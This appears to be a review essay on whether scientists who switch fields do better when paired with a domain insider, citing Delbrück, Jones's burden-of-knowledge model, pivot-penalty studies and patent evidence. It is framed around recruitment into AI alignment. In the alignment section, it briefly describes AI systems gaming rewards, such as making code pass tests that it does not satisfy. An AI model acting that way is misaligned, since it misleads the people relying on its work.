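# Pairing field switchers with domain insiders in collaborative research

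## The question, and why a partner from inside the field might help

Accomplished scientists sometimes leave their field and start work in another. Physicists have moved into biology, psychologists into economics, and computer scientists into the social sciences. Some learn the new field alone by reading, while others work on a project with a researcher who already knows it. Which approach works better matters to anyone who recruits senior scientists to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The question is much older than AI, and most of the evidence comes from other sciences.

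### How Max Delbrück got into biology

Max Delbrück (1906–1981) took his doctorate in theoretical physics and shared the 1969 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. He turned to biology because of a speculation by Niels Bohr. In atomic physics, some descriptions exclude each other, and Bohr wondered whether the same was true of living things, so that one could observe how an animal behaves or where its molecules are, but not both. In 1932 Delbrück took a physics post in Berlin because it was close to a biology institute (Hayes, 1993, *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*).

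In Berlin, Delbrück ran a private discussion group for physicists, which a few biologists also attended. The group included N. W. Timoféeff-Ressovsky, a Russian geneticist who worked on fruit flies, and K. G. Zimmer, who studied how the biological effects of radiation depend on the dose. In 1935 the three men published a paper on the nature of the gene. Garrison-Morton's *DELBRÜCK, Max*, an entry in a bibliography of medical history, lists who wrote which part: Timoféeff-Ressovsky reported what X-rays and gamma rays did to the flies, Zimmer analysed those results theoretically, and Delbrück built a model of mutation from atomic physics. He reasoned that genes stay stable in a busy cell because each of their atoms sits in an energy well, and only a large jolt, such as radiation delivers, can shift an atom out of its well. His partners supplied the flies and the radiation data. Hayes suspects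 that few geneticists of the day knew enough physics to follow Delbrück's part.

In 1937 Delbrück travelled to the California Institute of Technology to learn fruit-fly genetics from Thomas Hunt Morgan's group. Even with help from two of its leading members, he could not master the jargon in a reasonable time. Then he missed a seminar by Emory Ellis on bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria, and went to ask Ellis about it. Ellis showed him some rudimentary equipment and the clear spots that single viruses leave on a layer of bacteria, and Delbrück asked to join him. Ellis supplied the organism and the technique, while Delbrück contributed mathematics, including a way to estimate from the statistics of random sampling what share of virus particles produce a spot. Their one joint paper, published in 1939, gave phage research two of its key methods.

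Ellis went back to mouse tumours after a year. Delbrück then began his most celebrated collaboration, with Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who worked on phage in New York. They wanted to know whether contact with phage makes some bacteria resistant, or whether a few bacteria have already mutated by chance. Luria realised they could find out by growing many separate cultures, each from a few cells, and exposing them all to phage. If contact induced resistance, the number of survivors would vary between cultures only as much as random sampling allows. If mutation came first, a culture in which it happened early would contain many resistant descendants, so the counts would vary much more. Luria wrote to Delbrück, who sent back a complete mathematical theory two weeks later. The experiments supported mutation, and their 1943 paper founded bacterial genetics.

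One career like this doesn't prove a general rule. We can't rerun it without the partners, and people don't write memoirs about physicists who joined a biologist and got nowhere. The case itself is also mixed evidence. At Caltech, Delbrück was surrounded by excellent geneticists but floundered until he found a shared project. Luria was hardly more of an insider than Delbrück was by then. He later remarked that probably nobody else was then studying phage to answer questions about molecular biology.

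A wider set of cases also suggests, but does not prove, that an insider partner helps. In *Outsiders as Innovators in the Life Sciences* (Dietrich, 2006), the introduction to a book on some twenty outsiders to biology, Dietrich and Oren Harman judge collaboration crucial "almost across the board". The chemist Linus Pauling, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and George Price, a chemist who became an evolutionary theorist, all relied on insiders whose skills complemented their own. But Felix d'Herelle, a self-taught microbiologist, worked alone, and the engineer Drew Endy turned to fellow engineers instead of biologists. Because the editors picked subjects who had innovated, their collection can suggest how a partner helps but not how often.

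### Three arrangements that people confuse

A *field switcher* is a researcher with an established record in one field who starts work in another. A *domain insider* has a record of work in the field the switcher is entering. *Pairing* means that the two work on the same project, as co-authors or as fellow and mentor. Delbrück's work with Timoféeff-Ressovsky fits this definition well. His months among Morgan's geneticists do not fit it because, although he had plenty of help, they had no joint project.

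A switcher can also enter a new field without a partner. Alfred Wegener, an example in Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur*, studied polar air circulation for a living and had no formal background in geology when he proposed in 1912 that continents drift.

Another case is the mixed team in which nobody changes field. A surgeon and an engineer may design an instrument together while each stays in their own field. Studies of mixed teams are easy to quote in favour of pairing, but the surgeon in such a team never has to learn engineering. A switcher's position is hard precisely because they have to learn the new field while working in it.

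### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2009) gives a general reason to think a newcomer would need help. Nobody is born at the frontier of a field, he argues. Each person has to absorb existing knowledge slowly, and every generation's discoveries add to what the next must learn. Researchers can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower part of the field and relying on other people for the rest.

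In Jones's model, the cost of an education is (b × D)^ε, where b is the breadth of a person's expertise, D is the depth of knowledge in the area, and ε is a positive number. If depth doubles and the cost stays fixed, breadth must halve. The model also predicts that people in deep and shallow fields will study for about the same length of time, because people can choose between careers and won't study for extra years without extra income. People in deeper fields instead specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams.

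Jones checked this against American patents. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999, with an upward trend in all 36 technological categories. Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely per decade to change field between patents. Patents that built on a larger tree of earlier patents, his measure of depth, were associated with bigger teams and fewer such changes. Age at first invention rose by about two thirds of a year per decade, but averaged 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, as the model predicts. The ages come from the roughly 56,000 inventors whose birth dates he could find, who were not a random sample. Jones uses the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor joined him, but of the three inventors, only Federico Faggin knew how to turn the design into a working chip.

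That was a mixed team, and the people in Jones's model choose a speciality once and keep it. Extending this to field switchers is therefore an inference, though a natural one, because a switcher must either learn a second field in full or rely for part of it on somebody who already knows it.

Teams might also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper communication, costlier equipment or new habits about whom to list as an author. To separate these explanations, economists look for a *natural experiment*, an outside event that changes some people's circumstances and not others'. If the two groups followed similar trends before the event and diverged after it, the event is the likely cause. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) uses the collapse of the Soviet Union. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in some subfields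 and not in others, and their government had kept most of their work from foreigners. When that work became available around 1990, the frontier of knowledge abroad advanced suddenly, much further in some subfields than in others.

Agrawal and colleagues compared papers by mathematicians outside the Soviet Union over the twenty years before and the twenty years after its collapse. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in subfields where the Soviets had been strong, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the rest. Adjusted for other differences, the extra growth was about 8%, and it began only after 1990. Mathematicians in the Soviet-strong subfields also cited more Soviet work and specialised more. The pattern held in Japanese journals too. Japan received few Soviet emigrants, so this is evidence against competition for jobs as the cause.

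So a growing stock of knowledge does seem to push researchers towards collaborators. However, these mathematicians were mostly keeping up with their own subfields, and a rise in co-authorship shows that people sought partners, not that a switcher who finds one does better work.

### What an insider might add, and what it might cost

The most obvious benefit of an insider is background knowledge, including basics such as correct notation and suitable experimental designs, which Dietrich and Harman mention. An insider may also choose the problem or recognise which one is ready to be worked on, as Luria did. An insider may also know which ideas have already failed and so save the newcomer a wasted year. Studies of patents examine this filtering role.

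Filtering could also do harm. Bohr had led Delbrück to hope that he would find a limit on physical explanation, and that hope drew him to biology. He never found the limit, though as late as 1949 he still thought that the replication of living cells might lie outside the strict application of quantum mechanics. If a biologist had talked him out of the hope in 1932, it might have kept him out of biology.

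Insiders can also lend credibility. Price gained a good deal from having a well-known co-author, and the biologist Bill Hamilton used a ruse to get Price's most important paper into *Nature*. Some quantitative evidence comes from a much earlier career stage. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at one American university. Applicants making an average-sized change of discipline had a 5.3% lower chance of admission than comparable applicants who stayed in their discipline. The estimated penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a referee from the target field. That difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance between disciplines, though it was on two others. Even if the difference is real, the referee's letter may have helped by vouching for the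 applicant or by reporting the applicant's actual experience, and the result may not apply to established scientists.

The main worry about pairing is that an insider will pull the newcomer towards accepted views. The Works in Progress essay argues that specialists grow attached to their theories and learn to overlook awkward facts. Geologists had dismissed the matching coastlines that struck Wegener as coincidence, and a geologist working with him might well have told him the same. But the essay, like Harman and Dietrich's book, draws mostly on outsiders who turned out to be right.

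A partner can also share the newcomer's blind spots. In 1944 Oswald Avery's group in New York published good evidence that DNA carries hereditary traits between bacteria. Delbrück and Luria had both known of the work before it appeared, but neither saw how much it mattered. Hayes gives several excuses for them, including the general belief that DNA was too monotonous a molecule to carry information, but he thinks the strongest reason was that the problem looked biochemical. Delbrück had never studied chemistry, and Luria later admitted that both of them had been reacting, partly unconsciously, against biochemistry.

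Finally, working together takes time, because two people from different fields first have to explain their terms to each other and agree on methods. Zimmer remembered the Berlin discussions as lasting ten hours or more, two or three times a week, for some months. At that rate, a working geneticist spent at least twenty hours a week on discussions that he could have spent on fly research or on helping another newcomer.

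### Why the question presses in alignment research

Developers train modern AI systems on a great deal of data and then reward the outputs they like, rather than writing out rules for the systems to follow. A system may learn to earn the reward in a way nobody wanted, for instance by making a program pass its tests even though the program doesn't do what it is supposed to. Alignment researchers look for such failures, study the computations inside the systems, and develop ways for people to supervise work they cannot fully check.

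Their field is younger and smaller than the established sciences. It has few experienced people, so little of their time is available for newcomers. Its concepts are also unsettled. Researchers disagree about what it means for a system to have a goal, what would show that it is deceiving its users, and how far experiments on current systems apply to more capable ones.

It is unclear whether an insider helps more or less when the field is young. Jones's argument implies that a young field should have little to learn, so a good physicist or mathematician should reach its frontier fairly quickly without help. Delbrück's experience fits this. He could not master the mature genetics of the fruit fly, but he got into phage research within a year because there was little to learn. But where concepts are in dispute, much of what insiders know may be missing from the papers, including which questions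 they have tried and dropped. Insiders' accepted views may also deserve less deference than those of a settled science.

"Does best" can mean several things here as well. A pair may write a better paper than the switcher would have alone, while the insider does the thinking and the switcher learns little. A newcomer may learn fast and then go back to the old field after a year. Funders may care most about whether the move lasts, or about how much progress the field makes for each hour of an insider's time. By that last standard, other approaches, such as courses, compete with pairing. Delbrück's group taught an annual summer course on phage from 1945. Of some 130 people who took the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists, though some would no doubt have done so anyway.

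### Citations and fixed effects

Most of the large studies count citations, the number of later papers or patents that refer to a given paper, rather than measuring any of these things directly. Citation habits differ between fields and older papers have had more time to be cited, so researchers usually compare a paper with others from the same field and year. A *hit paper* is one among the 5% most cited in its field and year, unless a study sets another cut-off.

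Citations measure attention, which is related to quality but not the same. Two authors from different fields have two sets of colleagues who may cite them, so a paired paper could gain citations without being any better. Attention can also come late. Delbrück said the 1935 paper on the gene got "a funeral first class" in an obscure Göttingen journal. It became famous only ten years later, when the physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote about it in *What Is Life?*, so a citation count taken after five years would probably have missed that attention.

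Comparing people is also difficult because scientists who find good partners may simply be better scientists. *Fixed effects* address this statistically by comparing each person's works with that same person's other works, which removes lasting differences in talent, training or reputation. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* uses this method on biomedical researchers. When a researcher was one standard deviation more specialised, their papers drew about 25% more citations than they otherwise would. The gain shrank as careers went on, which suggests that senior researchers may lose less by specialising less.

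Estimates of the *pivot penalty*, the drop in a work's impact as its sources move away from those its author used before, can use the same comparison. But fixed effects remove only what stays constant in a person. If a switcher has an unusually good idea in the same year that an insider agrees to work with them, the paper will do well, and the idea's effect will be counted as the partner's.

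## Publication records of scientists who change direction

Comparing a scientist's work before and after a change of direction requires a measure of how far the scientist has moved. *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Hill, Yin and colleagues, derives this measure from reference lists and applies it to tens of millions of papers and patents. The team included Benjamin Jones, who built the burden-of-knowledge model. They didn't set out to test pairing, but their results are the obvious starting point for working out what a partner would have to make up for.

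### Measuring the size of a move

A paper's *pivot size* is a number from 0 to 1. To calculate it, Hill and colleagues count how often a researcher's papers from the previous three years cited each journal, then count how often the new paper cites each one. The two lists of counts are vectors, and the pivot size is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

pivot size = 1 − (p · n) / (|p| × |n|)

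Here p is the list of past counts and n is the list of new ones. The product p · n multiplies the two counts for each journal and adds up the results, and |p| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in p.

Suppose a researcher's recent papers cited three journals 8, 2 and 0 times, and the new paper cites them 1, 1 and 8 times. Then p · n is 8 + 2 + 0 = 10. The lengths of the lists are √68 and √66, which multiply to about 67, so the cosine is about 0.15 and the pivot size is about 0.85. If the new paper had cited the journals 4, 1 and 0 times, the pivot size would be 0, because the measure depends only on the proportions of citations, which would be the same as in the recent papers.

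Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the pivot scale. One had studied crime statistics and the spread of viruses on networks, and scored 0.95 for moving to forecasting the epidemic. Another scored 0.51 for moving from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine. The third, a virologist who had already worked on a related coronavirus in camels, scored 0.18.

A database that merged two people with the same name would create large false pivots. Hill and colleagues therefore checked 158 papers attributed to ten authors with pivots above 0.95 against CVs and online profiles. All ten large-pivot papers were by those authors, as were at least 96% of the 158 papers.

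Computer science poses a different problem because much of its research appears in conference proceedings, and databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal. A researcher who cites the same conference every year can therefore seem to have changed direction. Since AI researchers also publish heavily at conferences, the measure probably suits people entering biology better than people entering alignment.

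### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues sorted 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 into twenty equal groups by pivot size. In the group with the smallest pivots, 7.4% of papers became hits, compared with 2.2% in the group with the largest. Average citations were about 30% above the norm for the field and year at the smallest pivots and about 55% below it at the largest.

Papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as papers with large ones to reach the top 10% of citations. The advantage held at stricter cut-offs up to the top 0.1%, so the citation records show no pattern of large pivots usually failing but occasionally succeeding spectacularly.

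The penalty appeared in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to check, and the ten exceptions contained only 0.18% of all papers. In most fields it has grown steeper over the decades. It also appeared in 91% of patent technology classes.

Patents with large pivots also had a lower market value, which economists had estimated from the owner's share price on the day of issue. Investors have little reason to care about an inventor's colleagues, so this lower value is probably not due to newcomers having fewer friends to cite them.

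Large pivots are harder to publish as well. Of 1.07 million preprints released between 2015 and 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots later became published articles, against about two thirds of those with the largest. If unpublished papers count as misses, the 2.2% hit rate for the largest pivots drops to roughly 1.5%. (Hill and colleagues describe the drop as about two thirds, but their own multiplication makes it about one third.)

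Lasting differences between scientists who make large pivots and those who don't explain part of the penalty. In a sample of 3.7 million author-paper records from 2005 to 2010, the chance of a hit was 7.5 percentage points lower at a pivot size of 1 than at 0. Adding author fixed effects reduced the gap to 4.1 points, so these differences explain a little under half of the raw gap. In another sample, of papers from 2010, they explain about a third.

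Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same author in the same journal, where the readers and the author's standing with them should be similar. The gap was 3.1 points, about a quarter smaller than the 4.1 points for the same author across all journals. This suggests that an insider who mainly vouched for the newcomer with unfamiliar editors and readers could recover only a modest part of the penalty. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) offers an explanation for some of the rest: a cell biologist who wants to study linguistics has to learn that discipline's history and methods, which is hard and ought to be. An insider who taught the newcomer or checked their work might therefore help more than one who only vouched for them.

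A large pivot isn't quite the same as a change of field. When researchers published in a broad field that was new to them, out of 22 such fields, their average pivot size was about 0.7 instead of 0.5. Hill and colleagues estimate that an increase of this size goes with a hit rate about 2 percentage points lower, a relative drop of roughly 40%. They based this estimate on the general relation between pivot size and hits and did not analyze the switchers' papers separately, so it is only a rough guide to what a switcher should expect.

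The evidence on senior scientists is mixed. Among papers from 2010, the gap in hit rates between a pivot of 0 and a pivot of 1 was 6.4 percentage points at the start of a career and widened by about a tenth of a point each year. Hill and colleagues call the change small, which is true of a single year, but over twenty years it makes the penalty about a third larger. By the same estimates, a scientist twenty years into a career has about a 12% chance of a hit without changing sources, compared with 10% for a beginner, but this advantage disappears after a complete change, when both have a chance of just under 4%.

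However, this comparison mixes different people. Hill and colleagues also compared researchers with themselves, using only those who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. The penalty was then 3.1 points for people at least ten years into their careers and 5.0 points for those in their first three years. That difference could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the first comparison and fits the earlier finding that biomedical researchers gain less from specialising as their careers go on.

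### Retractions and COVID-19

Researchers may change direction because their work is already going badly, and fixed effects can't correct for this. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed people into new work, and identified retractions as one. When a journal withdraws a paper, scientists who were building on it have a reason to change topics.

One study identified 18,505 researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers at least twice before its retraction. It excluded researchers who had written the retracted papers, since they might suffer in other ways. It matched the rest with researchers who had published a similar amount and had cited other papers from the same journal and year, then compared how the two groups' work changed after the retraction.

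Relative to the comparison group, the affected researchers' average pivot size rose by 0.037 and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. In the broader group of 164,988 researchers who had cited a retracted paper, pivot size rose by 0.025 and the hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Researchers who had relied more on the retracted work changed direction more and had a larger fall in hit rate, as one would expect if changing direction causes the fall.

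The numbers are less convincing as an estimate of how much a larger move reduces the chance of a hit. Dividing the 0.7-point loss by the 0.037 move implies that a complete pivot lowers that chance by about 19 percentage points, more than four times the 4.1 points found by comparing papers by the same author. Unplanned moves may do more harm than chosen ones, but a retraction may also do damage unrelated to moving, for example by casting doubt on neighbouring ideas or wasting work in progress.

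A smaller experiment suggests that such damage is real. In 2015 a large project reported attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies from 2008, of which 64 failed. Hill and colleagues found 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed studies. Their average pivot size rose by only 0.014, yet their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the fall by the rise, as before, implies that a complete pivot lowers the chance of a hit by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is imprecise, but it is hard to believe that such a small move caused the whole loss. These experiments are good evidence that scientists do worse after their line of work collapses, but weaker evidence about a senior scientist who accepts an invitation into a new field.

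COVID-19 pulled people into new work instead. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on it from 2020. The pandemic affected all of science at once, leaving no unaffected control group, so they compared similar scientists. For instance, they took 6,406 scientists who had first published in 2005 and who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020. They matched each with a scientist who had started in the same year and field, had published about as much in recent years, and did not write about COVID-19. They also compared individual scientists' COVID-19 papers with their other papers from 2020.

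For papers too recent to have collected citations, Hill and colleagues instead used the share of each journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become hits. Among these recent papers, those with larger pivots appeared in less successful journals, whether or not they were about COVID-19. This remained true after adjustments for the authors' earlier impact and career age, team size, the number of new co-authors and whether the paper had a grant.

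However, the penalty was less consistent in COVID-19 research. Larger pivots were associated with worse journals in about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90% for other papers. Many fields produced few COVID-19 papers, so some of the exceptions may be noise. Newcomers may also have had less to catch up on because the disease was new to everyone. If so, the penalty might be milder in a young field like alignment, but the comparison can't tell that explanation apart from noise.

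### Physicists who were cited more after moving

*Become a better you* (Yu, Szymanski and Jia, 2021), a study of physicists, seems to contradict all this. It compared the first eight and last eight papers of 14,726 authors who had published at least 16 papers in the American Physical Society's journals. Yu and colleagues described each set by its mix of 67 physics topics and measured the change of direction as one minus the cosine between the two mixes, much as Hill and colleagues did with journals. They then grouped authors who had moved about equally far and checked how many were cited more for their later papers than for their earlier ones, counting citations in the first two years after publication.

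This share was larger in groups that had moved further, with a correlation of 0.78 across groups. (The relation is probably much weaker across individual scientists, because averaging within groups hides most of the variation.) The result held after Yu and colleagues adjusted for differences in how often topics are cited. Authors who had moved further published no faster or slower than the rest, after accounting for how many papers each had written.

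The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues could include only people who had kept publishing, so their data leave out any physicist who moved, failed and gave up. In *The impact of switching research fields*, a report for *Physics Today*, Berkowitz (2021) describes the result as applying to physicists who "enter and stick with" a new field. The data would also leave out a physicist who left for biology and published only in biology journals, even if the move went well.

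Most of the moves also seem to have been gradual. The change across a whole career correlated almost perfectly with the average change between neighbouring sets of eight papers, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that big changes happen step by step. A physicist can end up far from their original topic through a series of moves that Hill and colleagues would each score as a small pivot.

The choice to move may also distort the physicists' results. People whose early papers attracted little attention have more reason to leave, and their citations might have recovered even if they had stayed. An Zeng, who also studies how scientists change topics, asked Berkowitz whether physicists decide to move and then look for opportunities, or already have an exciting idea in the new field before they go.

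Hill and colleagues' measure captures the early part of a move between fields much better than what comes after it. Suppose a physicist publishes only in biology from 2000 on. By 2004, every paper from the previous three years is a biology paper, so new biology papers have small pivots. If those papers do well, they count as successes for small pivots, even though their author is a successful switcher. Hill and colleagues still found a penalty for larger pivots when they compared each paper with all of the author's earlier papers, but that record also includes more biology with each new paper the physicist publishes.

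A switcher's first papers may do badly even though switchers who persist end up better cited than before. Andrew Sornborger, a physicist whom Berkowitz interviewed, had published easily in high-impact journals as a postdoctoral researcher. When he moved to computational neuroscience, his impact fell and he struggled to publish. His citations rose again after he joined a large national laboratory, which he credits to its research topics, its teamwork and the absence of teaching. An insider would help if they shortened this period or kept a good scientist from giving up during it, but neither study measured whether insiders do this.

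### Why the results on teams don't settle the question

Hill and colleagues found that bigger teams and teams with new co-authors tended to have more impact. But papers with larger pivots still did worse, whatever the team's size and whether or not it included new co-authors. Scientists who turned to COVID-19 worked in teams that had, on average, 1.5 more authors than was normal for their fields, and they had unusually many new co-authors.

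Hill and colleagues' comparison of impact doesn't show whether working with an insider helps a switcher, because it splits papers only by the number of new co-authors, who need not be insiders. An economist entering epidemiology might bring in another economist, who would count as a new co-author despite knowing no more epidemiology, while an epidemiologist who had written with the economist before would not count. Hill and colleagues did record whether new co-authors came from the same field as the author, but someone from a different field isn't necessarily from the field the author is entering.

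A subtler problem is that most of these comparisons define a paper's pivot size as the average across its authors. If a switcher with a pivot of 0.9 writes with an insider whose pivot is 0.2, their paper scores 0.55. Testing whether the insider helped would mean comparing this paper with what the switcher would have written alone, at 0.9. But the analysis compares it with other papers that score 0.55, including papers by two people who each moved a moderate distance. Any benefit from the insider could therefore look like a benefit of small pivots.

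Suppose, for illustration, that the hit rate falls in a straight line from 7.4% at a pivot of 0 to 2.2% at a pivot of 1. A switcher working alone, at 0.9, would have a 2.7% chance of a hit, and a switcher paired with an insider, at 0.55, would have a 4.5% chance. The pair would look much better off, even though the same penalty would seem to apply to them as to everyone else. This wouldn't prove that pairing is worthwhile, because the insider working alone, at 0.2, would have a 6.4% chance. The switcher might have gained from the partnership while the insider lost, or the insider might have done nearly all the work.

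The fixed-effects comparisons use each author's own pivot size, which avoids the averaging, but they don't account for coauthors. The joint paper appears once as a large pivot by the switcher and once as a small pivot by the insider, with the same citation count each time. A proper test would compare switchers who moved equally far, with and without a coauthor established in the new field. Patent researchers have come closer to this than anyone working with publication records.

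### How scientists use collaborators to enter a field

Some publication studies identify insiders, but they measure whether a scientist enters a new area, not the quality of the resulting work.

Tripodi, Chiaromonte and Lillo (2020), in *Knowledge and Social Relatedness Shape Research Portfolio Diversification*, studied 105,558 physicists who published between 1977 and 2009. They assigned each physicist a speciality. For each of 67 other subfields, they recorded whether the physicist had published in it and whether they had a co-author who specialised in it. They estimated how close each subfield was to the physicist's speciality from how often papers combined the two.

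Physicists were far more likely to be active in a subfield if they had a co-author who specialised in it. The model's coefficients imply that the odds with such a co-author were about 13 times as high for subfields one standard deviation closer than average to the physicist's speciality, about 17 times as high for those at the average distance, and about 22 times as high for those one standard deviation further away. So physicists relied more heavily on collaborators the further they moved from their speciality, as the burden of knowledge would lead one to expect.

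The link between having co-authors in a field and entering it is partly circular. If a solid-state physicist writes a single optics paper with an optics specialist, that paper both makes her active in optics and gives her a co-author who specialises in it. To reduce this problem, Tripodi and colleagues split their data into three periods and used earlier co-authorships to predict later entry. Co-authors still mattered more than the similarity of the subjects. They also point out that if new work led to new collaborators, and not the other way round, co-authors should matter most in nearby subfields, where partners are easier to find. They found the opposite. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that people already curious about optics seek out optics specialists.

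Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) avoid the circularity in *Collaboration and topic switches in science* by looking at earlier collaborations on other subjects. They followed twenty topics in physics, computer science, biology and medicine. For each topic, they found scientists who had never published on it but had written with someone who worked on it, then checked who published on it in the following years.

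Scientists with at least one such contact were much more likely to take up the topic than those with none, and more contacts raised the chance further. If each contact had the same independent chance p of drawing someone in, k contacts would do so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2%, two contacts would give just under 4%. In most topics, though not in fluid dynamics or statistical physics, the real figures rose faster than this formula predicts, so several contacts together seem to have more influence than they would separately.

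The most productive and most cited people on a topic drew in more of their co-authors. Those co-authors were also more likely to write their first paper on the topic with them, which is what pairing means here. But among these prominent scientists, those who usually wrote with many co-authors at once drew in a smaller share of them, perhaps because they had less contact with each. If that explanation is right, an experienced alignment researcher who takes on many newcomers will influence each of them less. Venturini and colleagues caution that shared interests could produce the whole pattern. Two people who like similar problems may write together and later end up on the same topic without either influencing the other.

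Scientists often bring along people they already know when they start on a new topic. *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2022) studied 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each, and identified each physicist's topics by grouping papers that shared references. An existing collaborator had an 11% chance of joining the physicist's next new topic, or 25% if the two had written a paper together in the past two years.

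Highly cited physicists tended more than others to bring in collaborators with whom they had already written well-cited work. Zeng and colleagues conclude that it is hard to break new ground alone. They may be right, but their data don't show who knew the topic beforehand or who suggested the move. A trusted colleague who follows a physicist into an unfamiliar area may be just as new to it. Highly cited physicists also tended to choose collaborators whose earlier papers cited the same work as their own, whereas someone seeking a guide to a distant field would look for the opposite.

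Co-authorship can also hide how little a switcher has learned. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023), another study of physicists, suggests that having many collaborators lets scientists stay involved in many research areas with little personal investment. A scientist who appears from publication data to have entered a field may have contributed only a single calculation to someone else's project.

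Most doctoral students work under a supervisor who knows the field, so their records provide indirect evidence about newcomers who get help. In their study of PhD applicants, Xiang and colleagues also followed those who enrolled. Students who had made an average-sized change of discipline were about 11% less likely to graduate at any given point than those who had stayed in theirs, so they tended to take longer. But they published about as much and were cited about as often, and they were no more or less likely to be among the most cited fifth of their cohort.

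The study can't show whether supervision made up for students' lack of background, because it had no comparison group of students working without a supervisor. The absence of a citation penalty is consistent with that explanation, but it could also reflect the fact that admissions committees had already turned away the applicants they thought least prepared, and that beginners have little established expertise to leave behind.

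## Patent records of inventors who enter a new field with or without an expert

American patents list their inventors and carry codes for the technologies involved, so researchers can see when an inventor enters a field and whether a co-inventor already has a record there. Most studies of papers lack this information. In *Paradise of Novelty—Or Loss of Human Capital?*, Arts and Fleming (2018) used patents to examine whether inventors become more or less creative in a new field, and whether working with an expert changes the effect. Their study is the closest to a direct test of pairing.

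### What Arts and Fleming counted

The data track individual inventors across patents. Each observation is one person's part in one patent, so a patent with three inventors appears three times.

Arts and Fleming measured novelty by new combinations of patent subclasses, the fine categories into which the patent office sorts inventions. Suppose an engineer patents a fuel pump adapted to deliver insulin, and no earlier patent falls under both the subclass for that type of pump and the subclass for that type of medical device. The patent would count as novel even if the pump were useless, because the measure depends only on whether the combination is new.

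The measure of a patent's value was the number of citations it received from later patents within ten years, which is long enough to catch some inventions that people ignore at first.

An inventor counts as exploring a new field when they patent in a technology for the first time, and an expert is a collaborator who already has experience in that technology. These roughly match a field switcher and a domain insider, but many of the newcomers were probably not accomplished, since almost every field is new to someone with a single patent. A chemist with thirty years of research but no patents would also look like a beginner in these records.

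The analysis uses fixed effects for each inventor-firm pair, so it compares an inventor's patents in new fields with the same inventor's other patents for the same firm.

### What an expert changed

When inventors explored new fields, their patents contained more new combinations but received fewer citations, which is the patent version of the pivot penalty. The rise in novelty is less surprising and may partly result from how novelty is measured, because an engineer who patents a medical device after years of working on pumps is likely to combine the two technologies.

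The loss of value was smaller when the newcomer worked with an expert, and also when the newcomer used the new field's scientific literature.

A simple version of such a test looks like this:

value = usual value for this inventor at this firm + a × N + b × (N × E)

Here N is 1 if the field is new to the inventor, E is 1 if an expert collaborates, and each is 0 otherwise. A newcomer gains or loses a when working alone and a + b when working with an expert. Arts and Fleming's results correspond to a negative a and a positive b. With hypothetical values of −2 citations for a and 1.5 for b, an expert would reduce the newcomer's loss from two citations to half a citation.

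In that example, the newcomer would still have done better by staying in their old field. Arts and Fleming describe the loss as "muted", which is a weaker claim than that an expert makes a move beneficial. But someone who has already decided to recruit a scientist into a new field cares mostly about b, the difference between arriving with an expert and arriving without one.

Their finding about experts concerns value and doesn't show how experts affect novelty. An expert might help the newcomer avoid some elementary mistakes while leaving the unusual combination intact, or might steer the project towards combinations already familiar in the field, which draw more citations because more people work on them. A funder who recruited an outsider for fresh ideas would be happy with the first outcome but might regret funding the second.

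The finding about scientific literature matters for inventors who switch fields alone, because it suggests that reading can partly substitute for an expert. It also suggests that experts help partly by supplying knowledge. Reading journal articles doesn't get an inventor endorsements or introductions, so if using the literature reduces the loss, some of the loss probably comes from not knowing things. This evidence is weak, since inventors who read the research may be more careful in general that year, or may be working on problems where science is useful. Reading also helps only where people have written down what they know, which is less true of alignment research than of polymer chemistry.

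### The Michigan experiment

Inventors usually choose when to enter a new field, and they may do so when they are running out of ideas in their old one. Arts and Fleming therefore used Michigan's law on non-compete agreements, which pushed inventors into new fields for reasons unrelated to their ideas. These agreements forbid employees to leave for a competitor.

Michigan had long refused to enforce noncompete agreements. In 1985 its legislature overhauled the state's antitrust law and, apparently by accident, repealed the ban on them. After that, an engineer who left one carmaker might be unable to do the same kind of work at another, but could avoid the restriction by taking a job in a different technology. Inventors in states whose law had not changed faced no new pressure to switch fields.

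In this natural experiment, if Michigan's inventors began to explore new fields more often than inventors elsewhere, and the novelty and value of their patents shifted at the same time, the change of field is a plausible cause. Arts and Fleming report that novelty rose and value fell, consistent with their main results.

This tests the effect of changing field but not the effect of having an expert, because the law pushed people into new fields without determining who got an expert. The evidence that experts help still comes from comparing inventors who found one with inventors who didn't.

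The law may also have affected value in other ways. An inventor who changes employer to escape a non-compete leaves behind colleagues and equipment as well as a field. Non-competes also make it harder for a company to hire experts away from its rivals, so some of Michigan's newcomers may have had fewer insiders to work with. If so, part of the fall in value would come from lacking a partner, although nobody could separate that part from the rest. Like the scientists whose line of work collapsed after a retraction, these inventors also had less choice about moving than someone who accepts an invitation.

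### The expert as a filter

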